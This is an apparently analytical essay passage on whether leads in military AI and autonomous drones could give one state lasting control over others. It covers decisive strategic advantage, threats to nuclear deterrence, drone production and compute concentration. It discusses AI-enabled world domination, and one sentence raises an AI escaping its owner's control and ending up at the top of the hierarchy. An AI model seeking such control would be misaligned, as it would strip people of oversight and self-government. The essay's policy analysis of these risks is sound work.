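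How much this protects a state without the weapons depends on how long the war lasts. A four-month edge means little in a war that has lasted nearly five years, but it would have been decisive in Karabakh, where the war was over in six weeks. The protection also depends on which state is copying. Ukraine could respond to jet drones because it had some 450 companies working on drones, thousands of trained crews and a constant supply of wreckage to study. A country that met its first swarm on the first day of an invasion would have none of these and would have to rely on another country's. The United States asked Ukraine for help against the Shaheds within days of the start of the war with Iran, and Zelensky offered interceptors. This is the kind of outside rescue that Calcara and colleagues had in mind.

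Amodei's scenario would break this pattern, because the AI that directed the swarm would also redesign it, perhaps faster than any enemy could find a counter. The wars of 2020 to 2026 are a poor test of that, because the targeting software on Ukraine's drones consists of small models on cheap chips, both sides could build such software, and people chose nearly all of the targets. If one side could answer a new threat in days while the other still took months, its weapons would keep becoming more effective relative to the enemy's, and the ninefold advantage that 1,000 machines need against 3,000 opponents would look more attainable.

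## Could a lead in military AI become lasting control over other states?

An army that responds to every new threat faster than its enemy will win more battles, but premise 3 requires this superiority to become lasting control over other states. Like Amodei, the writers who take that possibility most seriously are thinking of a lead in AI as a whole.

### How a head start could turn into domination

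The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using it for a lead large enough for complete world domination. The holder of such a lead could then establish a "singleton". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his definition of a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. Bostrom argued that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, the first project to get there would probably have no competitors, but if the change took decades, several projects would advance side by side.

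Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn deterrence, leaving every rival unable to resist the state that held it. They think a bid for monopoly would provoke rivals to sabotage it.

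The proposed route to monopoly starts when AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The same systems would then design weapons and factories. Since each advance would help produce the next, the leader would pull further ahead, until its weapons could defeat whatever had deterred it from attacking. It could then end the race by forcing other countries to shut down their AI programmes.

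The first step has the best support. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that its early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do was growing more than 500 times as fast. They estimate that if AI research effort grew 10,000-fold over ten years, that decade would see a century's worth of technological progress, even allowing for slow experiments, and they expect research effort to grow by more than that. They also expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots and factories, and output doubles every few years or even months.

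All this could happen without giving any one state a decisive lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the country that developed it first would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

### What a twelve-month lead is worth

Suppose that two states improve their AI at the same rate and that one is a fixed time behind the other. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

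2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

If capability doubles every year, a state with a 12-month lead is twice as capable as its follower. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead spans four doublings, and the state is 16 times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
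| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The ratio between the leader's and the follower's capabilities stays constant if both double at the same rate. It grows only if the leader's double faster, which AI-driven research is supposed to achieve. If the leader's doubled every three months and the follower's every twelve, the ratio would grow eightfold in a year. The ratio can also fall suddenly if the follower steals the leader's model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

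It is also unclear what is doubling. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, "effective training compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, was growing more than tenfold a year, or doubling in under four months. A factor of 16 is therefore realistic on this measure. But getting from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, to GPT-4 took a 100,000-fold to million-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 16 is only a fifth to a quarter of that increase.

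Technology also grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and good ideas get harder to find. In the model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, technology grows in the long run at about 0.31 times the growth rate of research effort. A state with 16 times its rival's research effort would therefore have about 2.4 times its level of technology (16^0.31), measured as productivity. That lead equals about 70 years of progress at the 1.25% a year that they take as normal. A state with twice its rival's research effort would be about 17 years ahead. Their correction for laboratories and equipment that do not grow along with the AI would reduce these leads to roughly 48 and 12 years. Their figures describe the whole economy, so applying them to weapons gives only a rough idea of the scale.

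A 70-year gap in military technology would be decisive in most wars, but it might not be against a state with nuclear weapons. The forces of 2026 would have such a lead over those of 1956, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs. Modern air defences could shoot down many of the bombers that carried them, but a government planning an attack would want to be sure of stopping nearly all those bombers.

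The ratio also leaves out the time it takes to put an invention to use. If both sides need five years to turn a design into a working force, a state with a 12-month lead has the new weapon to itself for only 12 months, and it must win within that time. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, *AI and International Security*).

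In other situations a small lead could be enough. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, describe military traps in which a move looks attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. If a trap becomes apparent only ten steps ahead, an AI that can plan ten steps ahead can set it for one that can plan only nine. A lead is decisive if it takes a state past an important threshold, and the most important is the ability to attack a nuclear-armed state without suffering nuclear retaliation.

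### What AI would have to do to nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, called second-strike capability, protects them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and national security, name three ways to remove this protection. An attacker could destroy all the victim's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles launched in reply.

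Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, which also distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic for the attacker. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects large groups of satellites to find submarines by their surface wakes or with lasers that reach down 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow them. But the wakes show up only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather.

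A state could resist the tracking of its submarines by jamming the sensors or broadcasting recordings of a submarine from decoys. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. Finding these is a better fit for AI, which can search satellite images far faster than human analysts can. But even a country far behind in AI could take cheap countermeasures, such as hiding the trucks in tunnels, putting netting over roads, building decoys and moving them at night.

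The attacker has to destroy every weapon, or nearly every one. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, its chance of destroying all of them would be 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they would not be, because one breakthrough in sensing might expose all the weapons, or one successful deception might hide many of them. No government could find out which was true without attacking, because it could not rehearse the strike on the real target.

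Missiles in fixed silos have known positions, so their safety depends partly on launching before the attacker's warheads arrive. Pimpale argues that submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and that AI could find software flaws that let an attacker confuse warning systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons might be especially quick to destroy command posts and the nuclear weapons themselves. In a partial precedent, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia in June 2025 and damaged long-range bombers on their airfields. But the political scientist James Fearon draws the opposite lesson from that raid in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He suggests that if Ukraine could smuggle in drones, a threatened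 state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory and hide them there.

Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a counterstrike if its leadership was gone. According to an article in Lawfare, American nuclear weapons cannot be hacked directly because they are not networked, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be.

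Amodei worried that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash them or their leaders, but he considers mind control on that scale fanciful.

### Could cheap interceptors undo deterrence?

Perfect missile defence would make hidden submarines much less useful to their owner, but it is currently far out of reach. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are cheaper than interceptors, and a state can also deliver a bomb without missiles, as Russia could with its nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon.

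Pimpale replies that the obstacle has always been cost, which AI could reduce. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the enemy still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. He thinks AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

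His numbers do not quite support his conclusion. He forecasts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only bring its price level with the missile's, before counting decoys. Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic given his evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and administration, the work that AI could most easily take over, make up between about half and 70% of their spending. If that work became free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 while containing a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Even at equal prices, a much richer state could win by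 outspending its rival.

Most other analysts who have studied the question in detail expect states to remain able to retaliate. Fearon thinks that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike, because the plan would depend on thousands of untested steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on GreaterWrong, concludes that a large technological lead might make such a strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, report that a forthcoming study by Coates also finds a decisive advantage unlikely. Lalwani and Winter-Levy broadly agree, but make an exception for the case where AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. That state might not notice the danger, because its rival could get better at analyzing satellite images without leaving any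 observable trace.

The sceptics have the better case about a perfect strike, but whether an attacker needs perfection is a political question. Many academics believe that no leader would start a war knowing that 10% of Russia's warheads would get through, but American governments have long planned on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who shared that view and believed a rival was about to gain control of the world might accept a risk that Fearon finds absurd. Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

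The strong conclusion therefore runs into difficulty with nuclear-armed states such as North Korea, whose economy and population are tiny beside America's. But most states have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear deterrence protects them only if a nuclear-armed ally is willing to risk its own cities for them. Fearon accepts that advanced AI could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent. Such a state has to rely on whatever else makes conquest difficult, and history offers some evidence about what that might be.

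### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. The bomb helped force Japan's surrender, and the American occupation then rewrote Japan's constitution. Yet the monopoly did not stop Stalin from tightening his hold on eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Americans responded by flying food and coal into the city for almost a year.

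The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical parallel to a decisive strategic advantage, and the United States did not use it to take over the world. Winter-Levy attributes this to the restraint of American leaders, who did not want to start another war or be seen as aggressors, and did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

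The Americans also had less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. According to declassified figures, they had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. That was enough to devastate cities, but the Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe, and the United States could not have governed Russia afterwards with any number of bombs. The case is good evidence that a state can hold a unique weapon for four years without using it to seize control, but weaker evidence about an AI lead that would also supply factories, soldiers and police.

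### Threats rarely bring control

Political scientists have tested whether nuclear weapons help states get their way without fighting. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and non-nuclear states just under a third. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning the most powerful weapon makes other states obey. It does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear states may make harder demands.

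In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), however, Matthew Kroenig found that when both sides in a crisis had nuclear weapons, the side with more of them achieved its basic goals a little over half the time, and the side with fewer did so about 15% of the time. His data cover only about 20 crises, and the United States had more weapons in many of them, so its other advantages may explain part of the result.

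The two findings can both be true. Having nuclear weapons may add little to an ordinary threat, while having more of them may help in a confrontation between two nuclear states. Neither finding shows anything close to control. Even the states with nuclear superiority in Kroenig's study failed almost half the time, and when they succeeded they usually won a particular dispute, such as the one over missiles in Cuba, and the loser kept its government.

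Autonomous weapons might work better for coercion than nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks explains that carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate would be irrational, which makes the threat hard to believe. Against a state that cannot retaliate, the threat is still hard to believe if the dispute is over a fishing zone or a tariff. A drone swarm could sink one patrol boat today and destroy a power station next week, so a small state would have much more reason to believe a threat to use one. The poor record of nuclear coercion probably understates what an owner of autonomous weapons could extract from a state without them.

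### Could machines hold what they conquer?

If threats fail, the stronger side can invade, but strong states win these wars less often than they used to. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers nearly 200 conflicts since 1800 in which one side had at least about ten times the other's strength in soldiers and population. The strong side won 71% of them overall, but its share fell from 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45% in the second half of the twentieth.

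Arreguín-Toft attributes these results to strategy. When the two sides fought in the same way, such as army against army, the strong side won 76% of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, such as guerrillas against a conventional attack, the weak side won 63% of the time. Wars of the second kind drag on, and the strong side's public or leaders eventually decide that victory is no longer worth fighting for. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

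Machines would weaken this way of winning, because guerrillas cannot exhaust a public's patience by killing soldiers if there are few soldiers to kill. Machines could also reduce the number of people an occupation needs. A rule of thumb from the RAND analyst James Quinlivan (1995) is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants of a troubled country, or 800,000 for a country of 40 million. Very few states could send that many people abroad for years. If each machine could do the work of one soldier or police officer, and one person could supervise fifty machines, 16,000 supervisors would be enough.

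No existing machine can police a city, where patrols have to tell insurgents from civilians and persuade frightened people to talk. One of Ukraine's ground robots has held a trench, but that is a much easier task. AI surveillance could do part of the policing without patrols, by tracking every phone and face.

Afghanistan also suggests that eliminating an occupier's casualties would not be enough to sustain its control. After 2014, fewer than 30 American soldiers died there each year, yet the United States left in 2021, and the government it had supported collapsed within days. The occupation had failed to build a local state that could survive without it. An occupier with enough capable machines might not need such a state, because the machines could replace the local police, clerks and workers on whom occupiers have always depended, and whose refusal to cooperate has often defeated them.

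Empires have held this kind of control before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries, although the conquest owed much to smallpox and thousands of local allies. European states later ruled most of Africa with small garrisons and better guns. Premise 3 is therefore plausible when a weak state faces a much stronger one that really wants to rule it and has machines that can police as well as fight. The wars since 1950 are weaker evidence against the premise than they seem, because the occupiers had to use people rather than machines.

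### Would the control last?

Every empire so far has ended. Emperors died and their heirs quarrelled, soldiers changed sides, and subject peoples copied their rulers' weapons and ideas. AI could remove some of these weaknesses, because machines do not grow old and a ruler could design them never to desert. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

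Lock-in requires a very stable regime. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about 0.07%. Suppressing foreign rivals would help, but the regime would also have to survive succession disputes and struggles within its own government. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the winner of an AI race could remain stable internally. The winner could also lose control of the AI on which its power rested, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI itself might then end up at the top of the hierarchy.

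Foreign rivals might recover too. Patell and Guest point out that other states may expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they could catch up in AI or find some other source of strength. A dominant state could prevent this only by policing research and computing everywhere, indefinitely. That would be much harder if a small country could run advanced AI on chips it already had than if advanced AI required a few enormous data centres.

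## Is military AI capability concentrating in a few states or spreading?

A dominant state could keep others from catching up only if what they needed was hard to get. Premise 2 of the argument holds that few states will have autonomous weapons in decisive quantity. The evidence looks contradictory because a state needs several things, and they spread at different speeds. It needs drones with software that can find a target, and factories and parts to replace the drones it loses. It needs satellites, data and command networks to direct the drones. If Amodei is right, it also needs frontier AI and a great deal of compute. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year but relies on other countries' satellites. The United States leads in frontier AI, yet by October 2026 the Pentagon's main programme for small attack drones had ordered fewer than Ukraine builds in a week.

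### Why some weapons spread faster than others

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military technology depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Civilian uses lower the cost, because a commercial market pays for much of the development and pushes prices down. Reorganising can mean changing whom a force recruits and promotes, how it trains and how it fights. This is easier for forces that spend money on experiments, define their job broadly and are young enough to have few entrenched interests.

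Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and a new kind of navy, and very few countries have ever run a fleet of them. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but required less reorganisation. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, but a group had to reorganise around it, so young groups adopted it while old ones such as the Provisional IRA did not. The theory therefore predicts that an expensive technology that fits existing habits will strengthen the powers that are already strongest. A cheap technology that requires new habits is more dangerous to them, because their money doesn't help much and their existing habits make it harder to adopt.

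### Drones that find their own targets

Onboard target recognition for drones is cheap and already widespread. Russia's V2U runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial chip, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The site also reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout can identify 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its radio link or satellite positioning. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a fairly small Chinese company, sells a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" for a ten-inch quadcopter. If a company of that size can offer such a module, many countries could probably produce one.

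Russia also mass-produces a long-range weapon that uses the technology. The jet-powered Geran-4, which Russia first used in May 2026, carries a machine-vision module that can recognise and follow ground targets in the final stretch of its flight, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026). It is unclear whether the module chooses between targets or only confirms one that someone selected before launch. There is similar uncertainty about the Chinese module, for which Hosford relies on the maker's own description. Counts of drones therefore show only how many autonomous weapons a country could have.

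States that cannot make these weapons have usually been able to buy them. Israel sold its radar-hunting Harpy to China in the 1990s. Turkey's Baykar has sold the TB2 drone to more than thirty countries, and Iran passed the design of the Shahed drone to Russia. Even the United States, which has the world's richest military, now buys combat drones abroad. According to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones on 1 July 2026, for a delivery to the US Army, and the Pentagon has since ordered another 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company.

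Adoption-capacity theory would predict this, because the chips and cameras come from consumer markets and the guidance software shortens training to a day or less. Bogosian's point that almost any state can find a seller has proved largely correct for this class of weapon.

### Who can build millions

Buying a few thousand drones is much easier than replacing them month after month. The lowest estimate of Ukraine's 2026 output is about 7 million drones of all types, a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in UA.News' *Ukraine Will Produce Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and Seven Million Drones*. Zelensky puts output at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone. Even the lowest estimate is more than three times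 the 2.2 million drones Ukraine built in 2024.

Russia's output is harder to establish. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August that Russia was building about 3,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,800 propeller-driven ones a month. By October, it put output at 10,000 drones a month, a figure that presumably includes other long-range types and decoys, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). Small drones would push the total far higher. The EU's defence commissioner has cited Ukrainian forecasts that Russia would use about 10 million drones of all kinds in 2026 and 20 million in 2027. In Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*, the Ukrainian aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko called the second number "absolutely unrealistic". He also said nobody can count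 FPV drones properly, because workers assemble them from compact kits in scattered warehouses and add the propellers and warheads on site. Because assembly is so simple and dispersed, an enemy cannot easily bomb the production line, and a government with modest industry can set one up.

The United States is buying far fewer drones than Ukraine builds. The Pentagon had ordered 90,000 by late October 2026 for about $450 million, or $5,000 each, and plans to buy roughly 300,000 in all, according to *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* (Brest, 2026). Ukraine builds that many in eleven to sixteen days, depending on the estimate. The comparison is a little unfair because the United States is not fighting a land war, small quadcopters would have too little range for much of a war in the Pacific, and a drone stored for two years may be useless. But Travis Metz, who runs the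 Pentagon unit in charge of the programme, told Brest that the armed forces need hundreds of thousands just for training.

China's military output is not public, but its industrial base suggests that it could build more drones than any other country. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. Vision of Humanity takes these figures from Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Airbus's defence division. He argues that China is the main country able to combine AI with robotics and mass-produce the result.

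China's position is strongest in drone components. It makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. LB.ua reports that most of the components in Russia's jet-powered Gerans are Chinese. UNIAN's *Россия прячет производство "Шахедов" под землей из-за ударов Украины* reports that Russia's plan to build another 28,000 Gerans a year by 2029 depends on making more carbon fibre, for which China supplied 46 tonnes of raw material early in 2026. The Pentagon's second round of orders, for 60,000 of its 90,000 drones, was the first to bar Chinese motors and battery packs. Russia and the United States therefore both depend on Chinese suppliers, though only the United States is trying hard to end that dependence.

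China has begun to control these exports. Romanenko writes that its new rules cover items including brushless motors, speed controllers, some radio modules and larger engines, but leave out some antennas, navigation modules, servos and microchips. He expects the rules to reduce Russia's supplies without cutting them off. Final assembly of drones has spread to many countries, but component production has become concentrated in China. A country that builds its drones with Chinese motors could not be sure of replacing them in a war that China wanted it to lose.

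### Rich countries that adopt slowly

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request contains the largest known plan for autonomous weapons. It includes $53.6 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, which by itself would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets, ahead of Israel's and South Korea's, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that the money includes $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defending against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software that lets machines work together.

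The Pentagon's $54 billion request for 2027 does not prove that the United States is pulling far ahead in autonomous weapons, because it is unlikely to spend anything like that much. Of the total, $53.6 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority, and the regular budget request contained only $1 billion more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The committees that had acted by September backed the $1 billion. Senate appropriators later proposed an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He still hopes to find the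 money by other means. If he fails, the programme might get about $4 billion, or 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

Reorganisation may prove harder than finding money. Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy and deploy autonomous systems, with a target date of 1 October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress looked doubtful by December. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to limit funding for the existing autonomous warfare group, along with Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon submits reports Congress has already demanded. Adoption-capacity theory would predict such fights whenever a new technology threatens the budgets and careers that older ones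 support.

China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($278 billion), up 7%, according to Caffrey in *Budget Brief*. It gives no separate figure for autonomous weapons, so outsiders study procurement notices. *Machines in the Alleyways*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Three of the centre's researchers found that the Chinese military was testing AI for uncrewed vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target-finding on land, at sea and in space. They thought the pace remarkable, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Procurement notices are much better evidence of what an army wants and has paid for than of what works.

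The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group says that one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones, and that the drones can finish a mission without a signal. Hosford finds this somewhat more credible because China's civilian drone sector has made similar claims, though he cites no test that confirms them. The company's research institute is more modest in Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. It says the swarms still need to get better at spotting small targets against a cluttered background and at combining aircraft with ground vehicles and boats, and that tactics against an enemy who fights back are "still being explored". These admissions deserve more weight than the company's claims, because a state company has reason to boast in a state newspaper.

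*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2020 Brookings Institution judgment that nobody can assess the maturity of these Chinese systems with high confidence. The main reason, which still holds, is that China has not fought a war since 1979. The Chinese military may also have prepared for a different kind of war from the one in Ukraine. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes heavy Chinese spending on swarms and on large, sophisticated drones modelled on American ones, which are costly to lose.

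Other rich countries have had trouble too. EU members spent €418 billion on defence in 2025 and expect to spend €454 billion in 2026, but the European Defence Agency doubts that their plans will fill the gaps in drones and air defence by 2030. Dagens PS's *EU halkar efter Ryssland som bygger 3 000 jetdrönare i månaden* quotes a German official asking why industry should build capacity if governments won't make clear that they will buy the products. Taiwan has a strong electronics industry and faces an obvious threat from China, but in May 2026 its opposition-controlled legislature passed a special defence budget without money for drones, and in August it decided that drone spending would need annual approval. In *Can Taiwan Build Drones?*, Kessler also cites shortages of software, talent and testing, and thinks Taiwan's most realistic option is to make parts for other countries' drones.

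Ukraine is far poorer than any of these countries, and it has adopted drones faster than all of them. That supports Horowitz's view that money matters less than organisation when a technology is cheap. It also suggests that armies reorganise faster during a war than when they only expect one, but a country that might lose in six weeks can't count on having time to do so.

### Satellites, data and command networks

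A drone that can recognise a tank still has to get near one. A reconnaissance drone can guide it there over 10 kilometres, but over 1,000 kilometres a force needs satellites, secure communications and software that turns large numbers of images into a list of targets. Few states have all of these.

The American system is the most developed. By May 2025, the software company Palantir had contracts worth about $1.3 billion for Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse satellite imagery. Vision of Humanity credits Maven with helping US forces carry out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war with Iran, though those strikes also needed aircraft, missiles and bases that the United States had spent decades acquiring. In one year's spending bill, Senate appropriators proposed an extra $3.3 billion for the Space Force's satellite data network and $2 billion for tracking airborne targets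 from space. France, one of the more capable middle powers, plans to invest a total of €2 billion in defence AI by 2030.

Grantland and colleagues describe three narrow tools that Russia uses in Ukraine instead of an American-style network. Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza does range and firing calculations for artillery, and ZOV Maps shows units their own positions. Many states could acquire such tools, which seem to be enough for a land war along a fixed front but would not help much in finding a ship in the Pacific.

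Ukraine and Russia have the best recordings of drones fighting other drones and jammers, because they have fought the largest drone war. Neither the United States nor China has comparable data of its own. Britain has signed an agreement with Kyiv to use battlefield data in developing AI drone swarms, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). A state with money but no combat experience can evidently get some of this data by agreement.

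According to Horowitz's theory, complete networks should spread slowly because they are expensive and force armies, navies and air forces to share information that each would rather keep to itself. Smaller states can rent part of what they lack from commercial satellite companies or borrow it from an ally, as Ukraine does, but the company or ally then decides how long they have access.

### Frontier AI and the chips to run it

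Compute is far more concentrated than drones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. The figures are from early 2025, and the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. The order of the top two countries and their lead over third place are probably right.

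Companies owned about 80% of that computing power, so governments that use frontier AI mostly rely on access to systems someone else owns. The Pentagon tried to change this by requesting $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", but it sought all of the money through the same failed reconciliation plan.

China has done more than its smaller share would suggest. Stanford's AI Index, as Vision of Humanity summarises it, found that Chinese frontier models had essentially closed the performance gap with American ones, with less than 5% of the private investment. In late 2026, however, the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones, and the leading American companies have better models that they have not released. How much that lag matters depends on how quickly capability is doubling.

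American export controls have forced Chinese defence firms to use older chips. Grantland and colleagues consider this bottleneck "clearly transient" because Chinese efforts are meant to move 70% of the semiconductor supply chain into China by 2028. That figure is a projection, and even if China reaches it, the remaining 30% could include the machines that are hardest to copy.

Open-weight models are the main route to advanced AI for everyone outside the two leading countries. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and retrain them. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Vision of Humanity puts their running costs at as little as a fiftieth of those of American models. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed a billion downloads. Export controls do not apply to these models, and no supplier can switch off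 a copy that a defence ministry has saved. In early 2025, the Chinese state arms company Norinco presented a combat vehicle that runs on DeepSeek, another Chinese open-weight model family.

A small state can therefore have free AI that is months rather than decades out of date, an unusually short lag for military technology, but it does not get the chips to run it on. If two states run the same free model and one has 100 times as much compute, that state can run 100 times as many copies to plan operations, search for software flaws or design weapons. A state with a few hundred chips would have something closer to a small office of geniuses than the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei feared.

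Releasing model weights openly is also a commercial decision, made by a handful of companies, most of them in China. They could keep their next models private, or the Chinese government could order them to. States that rely on open weights would still have the old models but would fall further behind with each new generation.

Horowitz's theory gives mixed predictions for this layer. AI's enormous civilian market should speed its spread, and so far the models have spread quickly. But the best models are so expensive to train that only a few rich companies can do it. It is still unclear whether armies must reorganise much to use frontier AI. If AI agents can do staff officers' work in the form officers already know, adoption could be quick, and the existing great powers would gain most.

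### Would weapons that improve like software help the weak?

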